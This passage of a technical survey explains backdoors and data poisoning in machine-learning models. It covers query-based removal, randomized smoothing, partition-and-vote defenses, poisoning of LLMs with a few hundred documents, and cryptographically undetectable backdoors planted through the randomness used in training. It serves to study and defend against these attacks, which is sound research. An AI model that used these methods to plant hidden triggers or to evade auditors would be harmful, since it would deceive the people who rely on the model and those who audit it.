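The same approach works when the true labels lie close to a polynomial of degree d. Along any line, that polynomial reduces to one variable with degree at most d, so d + 1 points determine it. The defender draws d + 1 individually random points on a line through x*, fits a one-variable polynomial to the model's outputs there, and evaluates it at x*. As before, the defender repeats this and takes the median.

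With degree 2, about 920 repetitions give 99% confidence. They take fewer than 2,800 queries and no labeled examples, whatever the number of dimensions. Learning a quadratic function of 100 variables from scratch takes thousands of labeled examples because it has 5,151 coefficients, and the number of examples needed rises steeply with the degree.

The accuracy requirement rises steeply too. The model's output must be within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) of the true labels on all but a fraction 1/(20d) of inputs. For n = 100 dimensions, degree d = 2 and a tolerance of δ = 1, the error must be at most about 2.4 × 10^-10 on 97.5% of inputs, which few models trained on real data could achieve.

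A better proof might improve the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues show why the requirement has to grow quickly with the degree if the defender wants the true function's value at x*. Compare the constant function 0 with 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the center of the ball. In 100 dimensions, the two functions differ by 1 at the center but by less than 0.1 on more than 99% of the ball, because nearly all of the volume lies close to the edge. If the suspect model outputs 0 everywhere, the defender can't tell from its outputs which function is true. Raising 1 − |x|² to the fifth power gives a polynomial of degree 10 that still equals 1 at the center but is below 0.00001 on more than 99% of the ball.

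### Averaging over nearby inputs

In the 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues had proposed a simpler defense. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and averages the suspect model's answers. Other researchers had already used this technique, called randomized smoothing, against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool an honestly trained model. Randomized smoothing averages one function's outputs over noisy inputs, unlike the strategy of Christiano and colleagues that averages over nearby functions.

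Suppose the model's answers lie between −1 and 1, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged model's answers on two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most about 3.84r/σ, even if the original model was built maliciously. They also prove that averaging increases the model's mean error by at most 2Lσ√d, where L is the fastest rate at which the true function changes as the input moves. This second bound assumes the true function is smooth. If that is in doubt, the defender can test the averaged model's accuracy directly. The number of queries depends on the desired precision but not on the number of dimensions. About 1,060 queries give the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence.

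The noise has to be large enough to mask the attacker's alteration but small enough to preserve accuracy. Suppose the inputs fill a cube of side 1 in 100 dimensions, and the true function differs by 1 between two points of the cube. The points are at most 10 apart, so L is at least 0.1. For the proof to limit the added error to 0.1, σ can be at most 0.05. The smoothness guarantee then rules out a swing from −1 to 1 only for alterations smaller than 0.026. The defense may work better in practice, but the theorem guarantees protection only against very small changes to the input.

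An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that responds to larger alterations, as Goldwasser and colleagues warn. They note that error-correcting codes can make one of their backdoors survive noise that is small compared with the alteration.

An attacker who cares about one particular input, x*, can leave it unaltered and corrupt the model's answers in the whole neighborhood around it, as the later work by Goldwasser and colleagues explains. In the cube above, noise with σ = 0.05 moves an input by about 0.5, and more than 99% of the noisy copies stay within 0.6 of x*. A ball of that radius occupies about 1.5 × 10^-62 of the cube's volume, so the attacker can make every answer inside it wrong without measurably reducing accuracy. The average over the noisy copies is then wrong too. The averaged model still changes slowly from one input to the next, as the theorem guarantees, but it is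 wrong throughout the neighborhood.

Smoothing may stop Eve from selling tiny alterations to an address, but it does not stop her from passing everyone whose filing resembles a favored customer's. The line method resists this attack because it spreads its queries over the whole region, so an attacker would have to corrupt a noticeable fraction of all inputs to spoil them.

### Where removal cannot help

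Goldwasser and colleagues give two reasons why removal can't work for every task. Both concern defenders who can only query the model.

No removal procedure can beat training from scratch on every input distribution. The argument uses a theorem that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009. A removal procedure has to work even when the suspect model has no backdoor, and in that case it amounts to learning the true function with the help of queries. If the procedure works for every distribution, a learner without the model can imitate it. The learner collects a large random sample, treats it as the entire input distribution, and runs the procedure on it, answering queries from the sample. Inputs outside the sample have probability zero under this distribution, so queries about them can be answered arbitrarily. A rule that does well on a large enough sample also does well on the real distribution, so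 the learner gets the same benefit in nearly the same time without the suspect model.

This argument fails when the procedure is designed for one known distribution, such as uniformly random inputs, because a sample is very different from the uniform distribution over all possible inputs. Queries then almost certainly help with some tasks. For example, suppose the true function is a single product χ_S and some labels are wrong at random. Cryptographers widely believe that no fast algorithm can find S from random examples, but the Goldreich–Levin method finds it quickly with queries.

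The other limit applies even to uniform inputs, when the labels have no structure. Suppose an independent coin toss decides the label of each 20-bit input. A defender with 100,000 labeled examples and 100,000 queries to Eve's model can learn the labels of at most 200,000 of the 1,048,576 inputs and must guess the rest. A learner without the model can do at least as well with 400,000 random examples, which typically cover about 333,000 different inputs. So access to Eve's model reduces the data the defender needs by at most a modest factor.

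The obfuscation theorem of Christiano and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for defenders who read the code, since it also relies on a function whose answers are unrelated to one another. Unlike the theorem, the coin-toss argument needs no cryptographic assumptions, because its defender sees only the answers. It is still unknown whether reading the code could make removal possible for more kinds of tasks.

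### How the two games differ

Removal and runtime detection are closely related, but the attacker has different powers in the two games. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their choices as an inversion of those that Christiano and colleagues made.

| | Runtime detection | Removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the input distribution and the original or true function? | The attacker | Nature |
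| Who chooses the input x*? | Chance | The attacker |
| What can the suspect model be? | Any valid function in a known class | Any sufficiently accurate function |
| What does the defender see? | The full description | Answers to queries |
| Does the defender get true labels? | No | In some procedures |
| What counts as success? | Telling whether x* is a trigger | Accurate answers that hardly depend on the attacker |

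The removal game covers Eve's forty-bit password scheme, which the detection theorem leaves out, because it lets the attacker choose x*. However, removal works only if the true labels follow one of a few simple patterns, an assumption the detection game doesn't need.

The games also differ in what the suspect model must be close to. In the detection game, the backdoored function must be close to the original, which may itself make many mistakes. Eve's tax model could be wrong on 10% of filings and still meet this condition if the backdoor changes one verdict in a trillion. In the removal game, the suspect model must be close to the truth, so ordinary mistakes count as much as planted ones. A mediocre model with a tiny backdoor may therefore meet the condition for detection but not for removal.

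The removal game can let the attacker choose x*, partly because the defender doesn't have to recover any particular original. Letting the attacker choose x* would make the detection game hopeless. In the linear case, the defender still gets close to the true function at every input, because two linear functions that nearly agree on most of the ball can't be far apart anywhere in it. Christiano and colleagues' table of random bits was easy to defend for a similar reason, because no two of its functions nearly agreed. But their attacker had to choose the backdoored function from the table, whereas the removal procedure works on a suspect model of any form.

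*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation for a related threat, in which an attacker who hasn't planted a backdoor crafts inputs to fool a model when it is used. It shows that for classifiers, detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. For generative models, it constructs tasks in which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender can produce good outputs but can't detect the malicious inputs. A second answer that differs from a classifier's is evidence that something is wrong, but a generative model can give many acceptable outputs to the same input.

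## When the defender runs training on data an attacker may have altered

Suppose the tax authority gives up on Eve's model and trains its own. It now controls the code, the random numbers and the weights. But it still has to obtain past filings and their verdicts from somewhere, and Eve may have altered some of them. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for an attack that works only through the training data.

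Hanneke and colleagues study a version in which the attacker cares about a single input. Their example is a loan applicant who can change part of the bank's training data and wants his own loan approved. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of labeled examples.
2. A referee draws n training examples and one target example (x, y) from it.
3. The attacker sees all of these and replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples with anything they like.
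4. The learner trains on the result without knowing the target.
5. The learner wins if its model gives x the label y.

As in runtime detection, the target is a random draw, but here most of the labels are genuine.

### Training on separate parts

The main defense is to split the data into parts that share no examples, train one classifier on each part, and combine their predictions by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) showed how to do this with neural networks and how to calculate the amount of tampering each prediction can withstand.

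Suppose the authority splits 60,000 filings into 101 parts and trains one classifier on each. Each part has about 594 filings, more than the 459 examples a cutoff rule needs for 99% accuracy. On a new filing, 80 classifiers vote for an audit and 21 vote to pass it. An altered example can affect only the classifier whose part contains it, so it flips at most one vote. Altering 29 examples can therefore narrow the vote to 51 to 50 at most, and reversing the verdict takes at least 30.

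The number of altered filings that represents depends on how the defender forms the parts. Levine and Feizi assign each example by a number computed from the example itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Adding or deleting one filing never moves another, so it affects only one part. Replacing a filing may affect two, because the old version leaves one part and the new version can enter another. The verdict in the example therefore holds against any 29 insertions and deletions, but only 14 replacements. Hanneke and colleagues form parts by position in the list, so a replacement goes into the same part as the original and the verdict holds against any 29 replacements.

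The count assumes that an untouched part always produces the same classifier. Ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee this, because the result depends on the order of the data and on random numbers. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed.

The defender can calculate this guarantee without knowing whether anyone altered the data. If the vote is 80 to 21 and the attacker made at most 29 insertions or deletions, the same answer would have won with clean data. The guarantee doesn't cover whether that answer is correct.

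The guarantee also holds for any input, including one with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the vote therefore protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

More parts allow a larger margin, but each classifier learns from fewer examples. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and provably safe.

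| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

On the digits, the vote works even when each classifier was trained on only 20 images and is wrong half the time. The photographs are harder to learn from small samples, and nine changes are only 0.018% of the data.

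The defense works much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each classifier can then learn visual features from all the images without their labels, and take labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, the vote reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and half of the test images would still be classified correctly after an attacker flipped 392 labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the scheme's guarantees by using each example in several classifiers in a controlled way. There may not be much more to gain. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense if the base learner makes the best use of its data. This result depends on an unproved conjecture about how much poisoning any learner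 can withstand.

### The best possible error

Hanneke and colleagues showed that when some rule in the class fits all the true labels, the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee against every attacker is Θ(dη), where d is the VC dimension of the class and η is the altered fraction of the training data. The failure rate in runtime detection has the same form, with ε in place of η.

The learner splits the data into about 7ηn parts of about 1/(7η) examples each. The attacker can alter ηn examples, so the attack affects at most about a seventh of the parts. For the majority vote on x to be wrong, at least 1/2 − 1/7 = 5/14 of all the classifiers would have to be wrong about x even without the attack. A good learner trained on a part of this size errs with probability at most about 7dη. By Markov's inequality, the chance that so many err is at most 7dη × 14/5, or roughly 20dη.

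For example, suppose d is 10 and the attacker alters one example in 10,000. With a million examples, the defender trains about 700 classifiers on about 1,430 examples each, and the attacker can alter the training data of up to 100 of them. Each classifier errs on at most about 0.7% of inputs, so the vote is wrong on the target with probability at most about 2%.

No learner can do much better. This follows from the same shattered set that limits runtime detection, with each of its d − 1 rare inputs given a probability slightly below η. If the target is a rare input, the training data contain about ηn copies of it or fewer, and the attacker can usually replace them all. The learner can then only guess the target's label. The rare inputs have a total probability of about dη, so the error is also of order dη.

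More data doesn't help if the attacker alters the same fraction of it, because the limit holds for every sample size of at least 1/η. More computing power doesn't help the learner either.

The voting learner is deterministic, so the attacker may know everything about it in advance. Hanneke and colleagues also proved the lower limit for learners that use random numbers the attacker can't see. So when a perfect rule exists, secret randomness improves the result by at most a constant factor.

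One drawback is that a vote of many rules is usually not itself a rule in the class. A vote among 700 linear classifiers is harder to interpret than one linear classifier. Hanneke and colleagues give a method that produces a single linear classifier, but the upper bound on its error grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

### Noisy labels and the learner's randomness

Real labels rarely follow a simple rule perfectly, so even the best rule in the class usually makes some errors. Its error rate is called OPT. Hanneke and colleagues found a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant multiple of OPT plus a term of order dη. They also proved that the constant can't be brought down to 1, because for every deterministic learner there is a distribution on which the attacker can raise the error to at least twice OPT.

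They left open whether a learner that uses random numbers could avoid this. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that it can. The best guarantee is OPT plus a term of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

In the simplest case, suppose the authority gets many filings that look exactly alike, and half of them are fraudulent. No rule can be right more than half the time, so OPT is 50%. The authority trains a learner that follows the majority of its 60,000 examples, and the attacker may alter 1% of them. Because the examples are split almost evenly, an attacker who knows that the target is fraudulent can shift the count by a percentage point and make "honest" the majority label. The attacker can do the reverse for an honest target, so the learner is wrong almost every time.

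A learner can instead draw a random cutoff between 40% and 60% and predict fraud if the share of fraudulent examples is above it. When the attacker moves the share from 50% to 49%, the probability of predicting fraud falls only from 50% to 45%, so the error rate rises to 55% rather than 100%. However, when the true share is, say, 55%, the learner sometimes predicts the less likely answer. Ignoring sampling error, the total excess error in this example is at most 7.5 percentage points for any true share.

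Widening the cutoff range reduces the influence of the attacker's shift but causes more mistakes even when there is no attack. The best width and the resulting excess error are both of order √η.

This works just as well if the attacker sees the random cutoff before altering the data. The attacker fixed the true share before the learner drew the cutoff, and moving the share by a point changes the prediction only if the cutoff falls within that point, which has a 5% probability whether or not the attacker can see the cutoff. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any learner with secret randomness can be turned into one that does as well with public randomness.

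Their general learner picks a rule at random, and each rule's probability falls exponentially as its errors on the training data increase. Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to average over functions near a suspect model.

Noisy labels make the defender's position much worse. With d = 10 and one altered example in 10,000, dη is 0.1% but √(dη) is 3.2%. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, but the ratio between them grows as η shrinks.

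### A few hundred documents

These bounds depend on the fraction of the data that the attacker alters. For language models, experiments suggest that the number of altered documents matters more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a harmless, easily measured behavior: the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase.

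Inserting 250 documents was enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), which was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. So the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison.

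Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of data while holding the model fixed. The two smaller models were about equally vulnerable with half or twice the usual data. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor varies with the behavior. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) found that a backdoor affecting the model's use of software tools never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success, while their share of the data did not.

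This is consistent with the result from Hanneke and colleagues. If the attacker always inserts 250 documents and the class of rules stays fixed, η falls as the data grow, and the best learner becomes safer. Ordinary training is not the best learner, because it doesn't limit how much a few documents can influence the result. An input with a trigger phrase also isn't a random draw. Clean text that never contains the phrase gives the model no evidence against what it learns from the 250 documents, which may be why adding more clean text helps so little.

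The theorem also gives no useful guarantee at this scale. If the VC dimension of the largest model is about 13 billion, dη is roughly 21,000, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

In principle, the vote would still protect the defender. To withstand 250 inserted documents, the defender would have to split the training data into at least 501 parts, and even then the protection would hold only if all the classifiers agreed. Each part would contain about 520 million tokens. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model of 26 million parameters, which is one five-hundredth the size of the original and far too small to do the same work.

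### Planted patterns and natural features

The defender could instead find the altered examples and delete them, which would take less compute. Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that finding them is impossible without further assumptions, because a planted pattern may look exactly like a natural feature of the data.

Suppose 200 filings carry an unusual stamp and all have the verdict "honest". One careful accountant may have prepared them, in which case the stamp really is a sign of honesty, or Eve may have inserted them so that she can later sell the stamp to tax evaders. The data can be identical in both cases, so any procedure that uses only the data gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one.

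The vote avoids this problem by assuming a limit on how many examples the attacker altered, so it doesn't need to identify them. If the stamp appears in few enough parts of the training data, the other classifiers outvote those that learned it. This happens even if the stamp is genuine, so the accountant's clients lose the benefit of the stamp along with Eve's.

Defenses also commonly assume that the defender has some data that nobody has altered. If a pattern appears in 0.1% of the training data and is natural, a trusted sample of 10,000 examples should contain about ten instances of it, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. Its absence would therefore be strong evidence of tampering. For patterns as rare as those in the study by Souly and colleagues, the defender needs nearly three million trusted documents of similar length to have a 99% chance of seeing a natural pattern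 at least once. The defender also has to know which pattern to look for.

Researchers have proposed many defenses that rely on assumptions like these, but their tests have often been too easy. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, about a third of which act during training. Over 73% of the defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs. Few researchers had tested their defense against an attacker who knew about it. Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on selected defenses that act before, during or after training. Many results were substantially worse on harder data and against less conspicuous triggers.

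The simplest remedy for a backdoored language model is further training on clean data, but results have been mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, and the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They didn't test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the initial training data can survive such training even when all the later data are clean.

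### Rules that labels can teach

A defender who can't reliably keep a backdoor out may still be able to work out what triggers it. The obfuscation theorem shows that an attacker who writes the function directly can hide a trigger from any fast defender. Kaneko proves that an attacker can't get comparable protection for a trigger rule through training labels alone.

Let V be the trigger rule, so V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger. The attacker draws m inputs at random from a distribution D, which they may choose based on V, and labels them with V. A public training procedure, Train, turns this labeled sample S into a model. The rest of the procedure, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers, may not depend on V. Kaneko also assumes a fast check B for whether a model shows the attacker's chosen behavior on a given input. The attack succeeds if, on inputs drawn from D,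 the model fails to show this behavior on at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and shows it on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs.

The lemma states that the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is then a fast learner for V. The proof takes only a few lines. Running the training and the check takes polynomial time, and the result depends on V only through the labeled sample, which is what it means to be a learner. The learner errs exactly when the model misses a trigger or misbehaves on another input. Its error rate is therefore at most

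ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0],

which is no larger than the greater of ε₁ and ε₀. For example, a model that misses 13% of triggers and misbehaves on 5% of other inputs gives a learner with an error rate of 9% when half of the inputs are triggers.

So if no fast algorithm can learn V, no fast training procedure can plant it through labels. If a procedure can plant V, a defender with an equally large labeled sample from D can run the same procedure and get a copy that is about as accurate. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key in the model's input or system prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

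Mathematically, the lemma does little more than restate the definition of poisoning, but it is useful because it shows which attacks to worry about. An attacker who wants a trigger rule with cryptographic protection has to get it into the model by some means other than poisoning.

### Two secret rules

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker had a secret list of 16 weights, and an input was a trigger if its weighted sum, divided by 1,024, left a remainder of at least 512.

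In the easy version, one secret position had weight 1 and the others had weight 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in that position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Half of all inputs were triggers in both versions. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed response to triggers, and the defender trained the same base model on an equal number of labeled examples to detect triggers.

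With 10,000 triggers, the results on new inputs were as follows, where 0.50 is what guessing achieves:

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

When trained on the hard rule, the attacker's models memorized many of the labels without learning anything that applied to new inputs. Their accuracy on the training examples was 0.82 to 0.87.

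The experiment supports the lemma for the way people train language models, but it doesn't test cryptographic hardness. Cryptographers believe the hard rule is infeasible to learn when the list of weights is much longer than the 16 used here. For 16 weights, Kaneko claims only that learners that adjust their parameters in small steps, as neural networks do, fail to learn the rule. Such training is also far from the best possible, even on the easy rule. The language models were still well short of perfect after thousands of examples, while a program that knew the form of the rule could try all 16 positions and identify the right one from 11 random examples with more than 99% probability.

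A second experiment used triggers that had to contain all k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Adding strings made the rule harder to plant and to reconstruct, by about the same amount. The attacker and the defender reached 95% accuracy at sample sizes no more than one step apart, on a scale where each step roughly triples the size. Kaneko also applied the method to three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's average accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was between 0.80 and 0.88.

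### What the lemma leaves out

The defender in these experiments starts with thousands of known triggers. A real defender might have only a handful from an investigation, and with ten triggers Kaneko's defender did no better than guessing, even on the easy rule. Kaneko treats how to get labeled triggers as a separate question and studies only how hard it is to learn from them.

In part of the second experiment, the defender started without any labels. The defender used a published method to search the backdoored model for strings that might trigger the backdoor, then labeled inputs by running the model on them. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

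The lemma also requires the training inputs to be random draws from the distribution on which the backdoor will operate, so it does not cover attacks in which the attacker designs the inputs around the rule. Souly and colleagues mention one such attack by other researchers, which taught a language model responses to secret prompts that never appeared in its training data. Abad and colleagues regard attacks that leave every label correct as more realistic than those that change labels, and found that researchers rarely test defenses against correct-label attacks. Text can also describe a rule in words, which the lemma does not cover because such a description is not a labeled random input.

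These exclusions leave open whether a poisoning attack with cryptographic protection exists. Kaneko reports that in every known cryptographic backdoor, the attacker puts the rule into the model by some means other than labels, and that no known poisoning attack has used crafted inputs to achieve the same protection.

### What a reconstructed rule adds

The function h in the lemma is a backdoored model combined with a check of its output. A defender who has the suspect model and can recognize the attacker's chosen behavior already has such a function, without labeled triggers or training. To test whether an input is a trigger, the defender runs the model on it in isolation and checks the output. This works however the backdoor got into the model, even if the attacker inserted it directly.

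When the planted response is a fixed, recognizable phrase, as in Kaneko's experiments, a reconstructed rule adds little to runtime detection. A classifier trained on the suspect model's labels mostly reproduces that model's behavior. It may take less compute to run, and it can screen inputs before they reach the model, but it is another set of weights rather than a readable description of the rule.

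Reconstruction is more useful when the bad behavior looks ordinary. Eve's model answers "honest" to filings that contain the trigger, as it does to most filings. The authority can't tell from the answer that something is wrong, so it needs labels from elsewhere, perhaps from audits that uncovered Eve's customers. With enough labels, it can train a classifier to recognize other filings that contain the trigger.

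Even then, triggers are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber correct ones unless the classifier were much more accurate than those in the experiments.

A defender who can recognize triggers also may not be able to produce them. Similarly, anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one. Kaneko's definition of a reconstructed rule covers only recognition. That is enough for a filter, but a defender who wanted new triggers to test a repaired model might still have to search for them.

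The authority could also use a reconstructed rule to repair its model. It could apply the rule to the filings it trained on, remove those that Eve probably altered, and train again. False alarms would matter less here, because losing 5% of the genuine filings usually does little harm to a model with plenty of data.

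## When the attacker controls only the randomness of training

Suppose the tax authority has clean data and a training program it trusts, but not enough computers. It hires Eve to run the program and send back the weights. Eve's machines also supply the random numbers used in training. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some kinds of network, someone who controls only these numbers can plant a backdoor that no fast algorithm can detect.

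### What each side controls and sees

Eve runs the prescribed program on the prescribed data, but replaces the fresh random numbers it calls for with ones she has crafted, and keeps a matching secret key. With the key, she can slightly alter any filing so that the model's classification flips. The authority sees all the weights and the training data, and Eve can even hand over the random numbers she used. Even so, no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can distinguish her model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

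The theorem covers random Fourier features, a method for training networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, shifts it, and applies a cosine. The program draws the hidden layer's weights from a Gaussian distribution, and training sets only the output layer. The theorem holds for any method of training the output layer, including methods meant to make a model robust to altered inputs. The proof also assumes that no input lies extremely close to the model's decision boundary. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, under a different assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which are more common.

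The backdoor for cosine networks depends on the assumption that at least one of two standard problems about short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. So this backdoor, unlike the one in the theorem of Christiano and colleagues, needs no obfuscation.

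If each input consists of d numbers, Eve can pick any whole number c and change at most d^(1/c) of them. For d = 10,000, that is 100 entries when c = 2 and only 10 when c = 4. But the proof that her backdoor is hidden relies on a lattice problem of dimension d^(1/c), and a ten-dimensional lattice problem is easy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee secrecy when c = 4. If the network's size is fixed, an attacker has to give up some secrecy to make smaller alterations.

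The key has another weakness, which Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. Eve alters every input in the same way, so an auditor who obtained one customer's filing from before and after the alteration could recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

Eve's key may also be less useful than it seems. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in such a network than the key provides. The same procedure must work about as well on honestly trained networks of this kind, because otherwise it would be a fast way to detect the backdoor. Using honestly generated random numbers would therefore deprive Eve of her key but leave the network about as easy to fool.

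The 2022 work also describes a different backdoor, based on digital signatures, for a trainer who can edit the finished model. It works in any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help an outsider make new ones. The proof that it is undetectable covers only defenders who query the model without reading its weights. A defender who reads the weights may notice the part of the model that checks signatures, but even then no fast algorithm can find an input that triggers the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be undetectable to someone who reads the weights and also prevent outsiders from learning to make new triggering inputs from existing ones.

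### When unlimited computing hardly helps

Bogdanov and colleagues, whose work appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random Gaussian matrix to produce a smaller set of m numbers, and training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
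- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The network can otherwise have many layers and use a standard type of unit. This result partly meets AISI's request for undetectable backdoors that impose less structure on the network than the cosine construction does.

For any input, Eve's secret gives her a different input to which the model responds almost identically, but the backdoor doesn't let her choose the verdict. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated it on a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The altered picture of an ankle boot got a list much closer to the original's than another picture of a boot did. This kind of backdoor threatens systems that compare inputs, such as those that match faces or documents, because they could mistake two different inputs for the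 same one.

The theorem states that the total variation distance between the full descriptions of clean and backdoored models is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This bound needs no cryptographic assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that LWE is hard only to prove that nobody without the secret can efficiently find such pairs of inputs.

Suppose the first layer reduces a million inputs to 1,000 numbers, and a defender is equally likely to receive a clean or a backdoored model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a fast test that adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, a sum that tends to be very slightly smaller in a backdoored model. Here, the test is right about 50.4% of the time. If we ignore an unspecified constant in the theorem, no other test, however slow, can be right more than about 54% of the time.

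This small advantage grows when the test is applied to many models. The clothing network reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and at that size the same test would be right about 58% of the time for one model. For a batch of 67 independently trained models, either all clean or all backdoored, it would be right about 95% of the time.

A defender with unlimited time could find one of the secret pairs by trying every possibility. But networks trained honestly also contain such pairs, so finding one would not prove that the network has a backdoor. Eve's advantage is that she knows a pair that nobody else can find in a reasonable time.

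If someone else draws the first layer honestly at random, Eve loses this advantage and is in the same position as everyone else. The close pairs still exist in the network, but nobody knows them, and under the LWE assumption no fast algorithm can find a pair anywhere near as close.

The statistical guarantee fails if Eve wants too strong a backdoor. In experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs, the difference between the model's outputs on a planted pair was 200 to 400 million times smaller than on the best pair found by three other algorithms. An honest network of that size would almost never contain a pair that close, so an exhaustive search would expose Eve. Bogdanov and colleagues concede that the two kinds of model are no longer statistically close when the backdoor is this strong, but think it plausible that no fast test can tell them apart.

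A trainer can also plant such a secret for a harmless purpose, revealing it later to prove that they trained the model. Anyone can check the claim with two queries.

| | Signature backdoor | Cosine networks | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the trainer tamper with? | The finished model | Random numbers | Random numbers |
| What does the defender see? | Answers to queries | Weights, data and random numbers | Weights, data and random numbers |
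| Which defenders fail to detect it? | Fast ones | Fast ones | All, apart from a small edge |
| What does undetectability rest on? | One-way functions | Lattice problems | No assumption |
| What can the trainer do? | Choose the verdict on a slightly altered input | Reverse the verdict on a slightly altered input | Find a different input with nearly the same output |

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports a related attack on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, but it edits the weights after training. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that defenders can't detect the attack.

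### Where the random numbers come from

The authority's check has to involve random numbers that Eve didn't choose. If the authority reruns the training from the numbers Eve reports, the weights will match hers, because the backdoor comes from those numbers and the rerun reproduces it. A proof that Eve ran the program correctly has the same gap if it shows only that some random numbers lead to these weights.

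The authority can send Eve a seed from which a fixed generator derives all the random numbers. This protects the authority, but anyone who later gets the model has to trust that the authority chose the seed honestly. A public source, such as a lottery draw or a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times, avoids that problem if nobody involved can influence or predict it.

If the parties don't trust any outside source, they can produce the seed together by a coin-flipping protocol:

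1. Eve and the authority each pick a random string of bits and publish a commitment to it, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the string without revealing it.
2. Both reveal their strings and check them against the fingerprints.
3. They combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ.

The seed is random as long as one of them chose their string at random. If the authority picks 0110 and Eve picks 1010, the seed is 1100. Without the commitments, whoever revealed their string last could choose it to produce any seed they liked.

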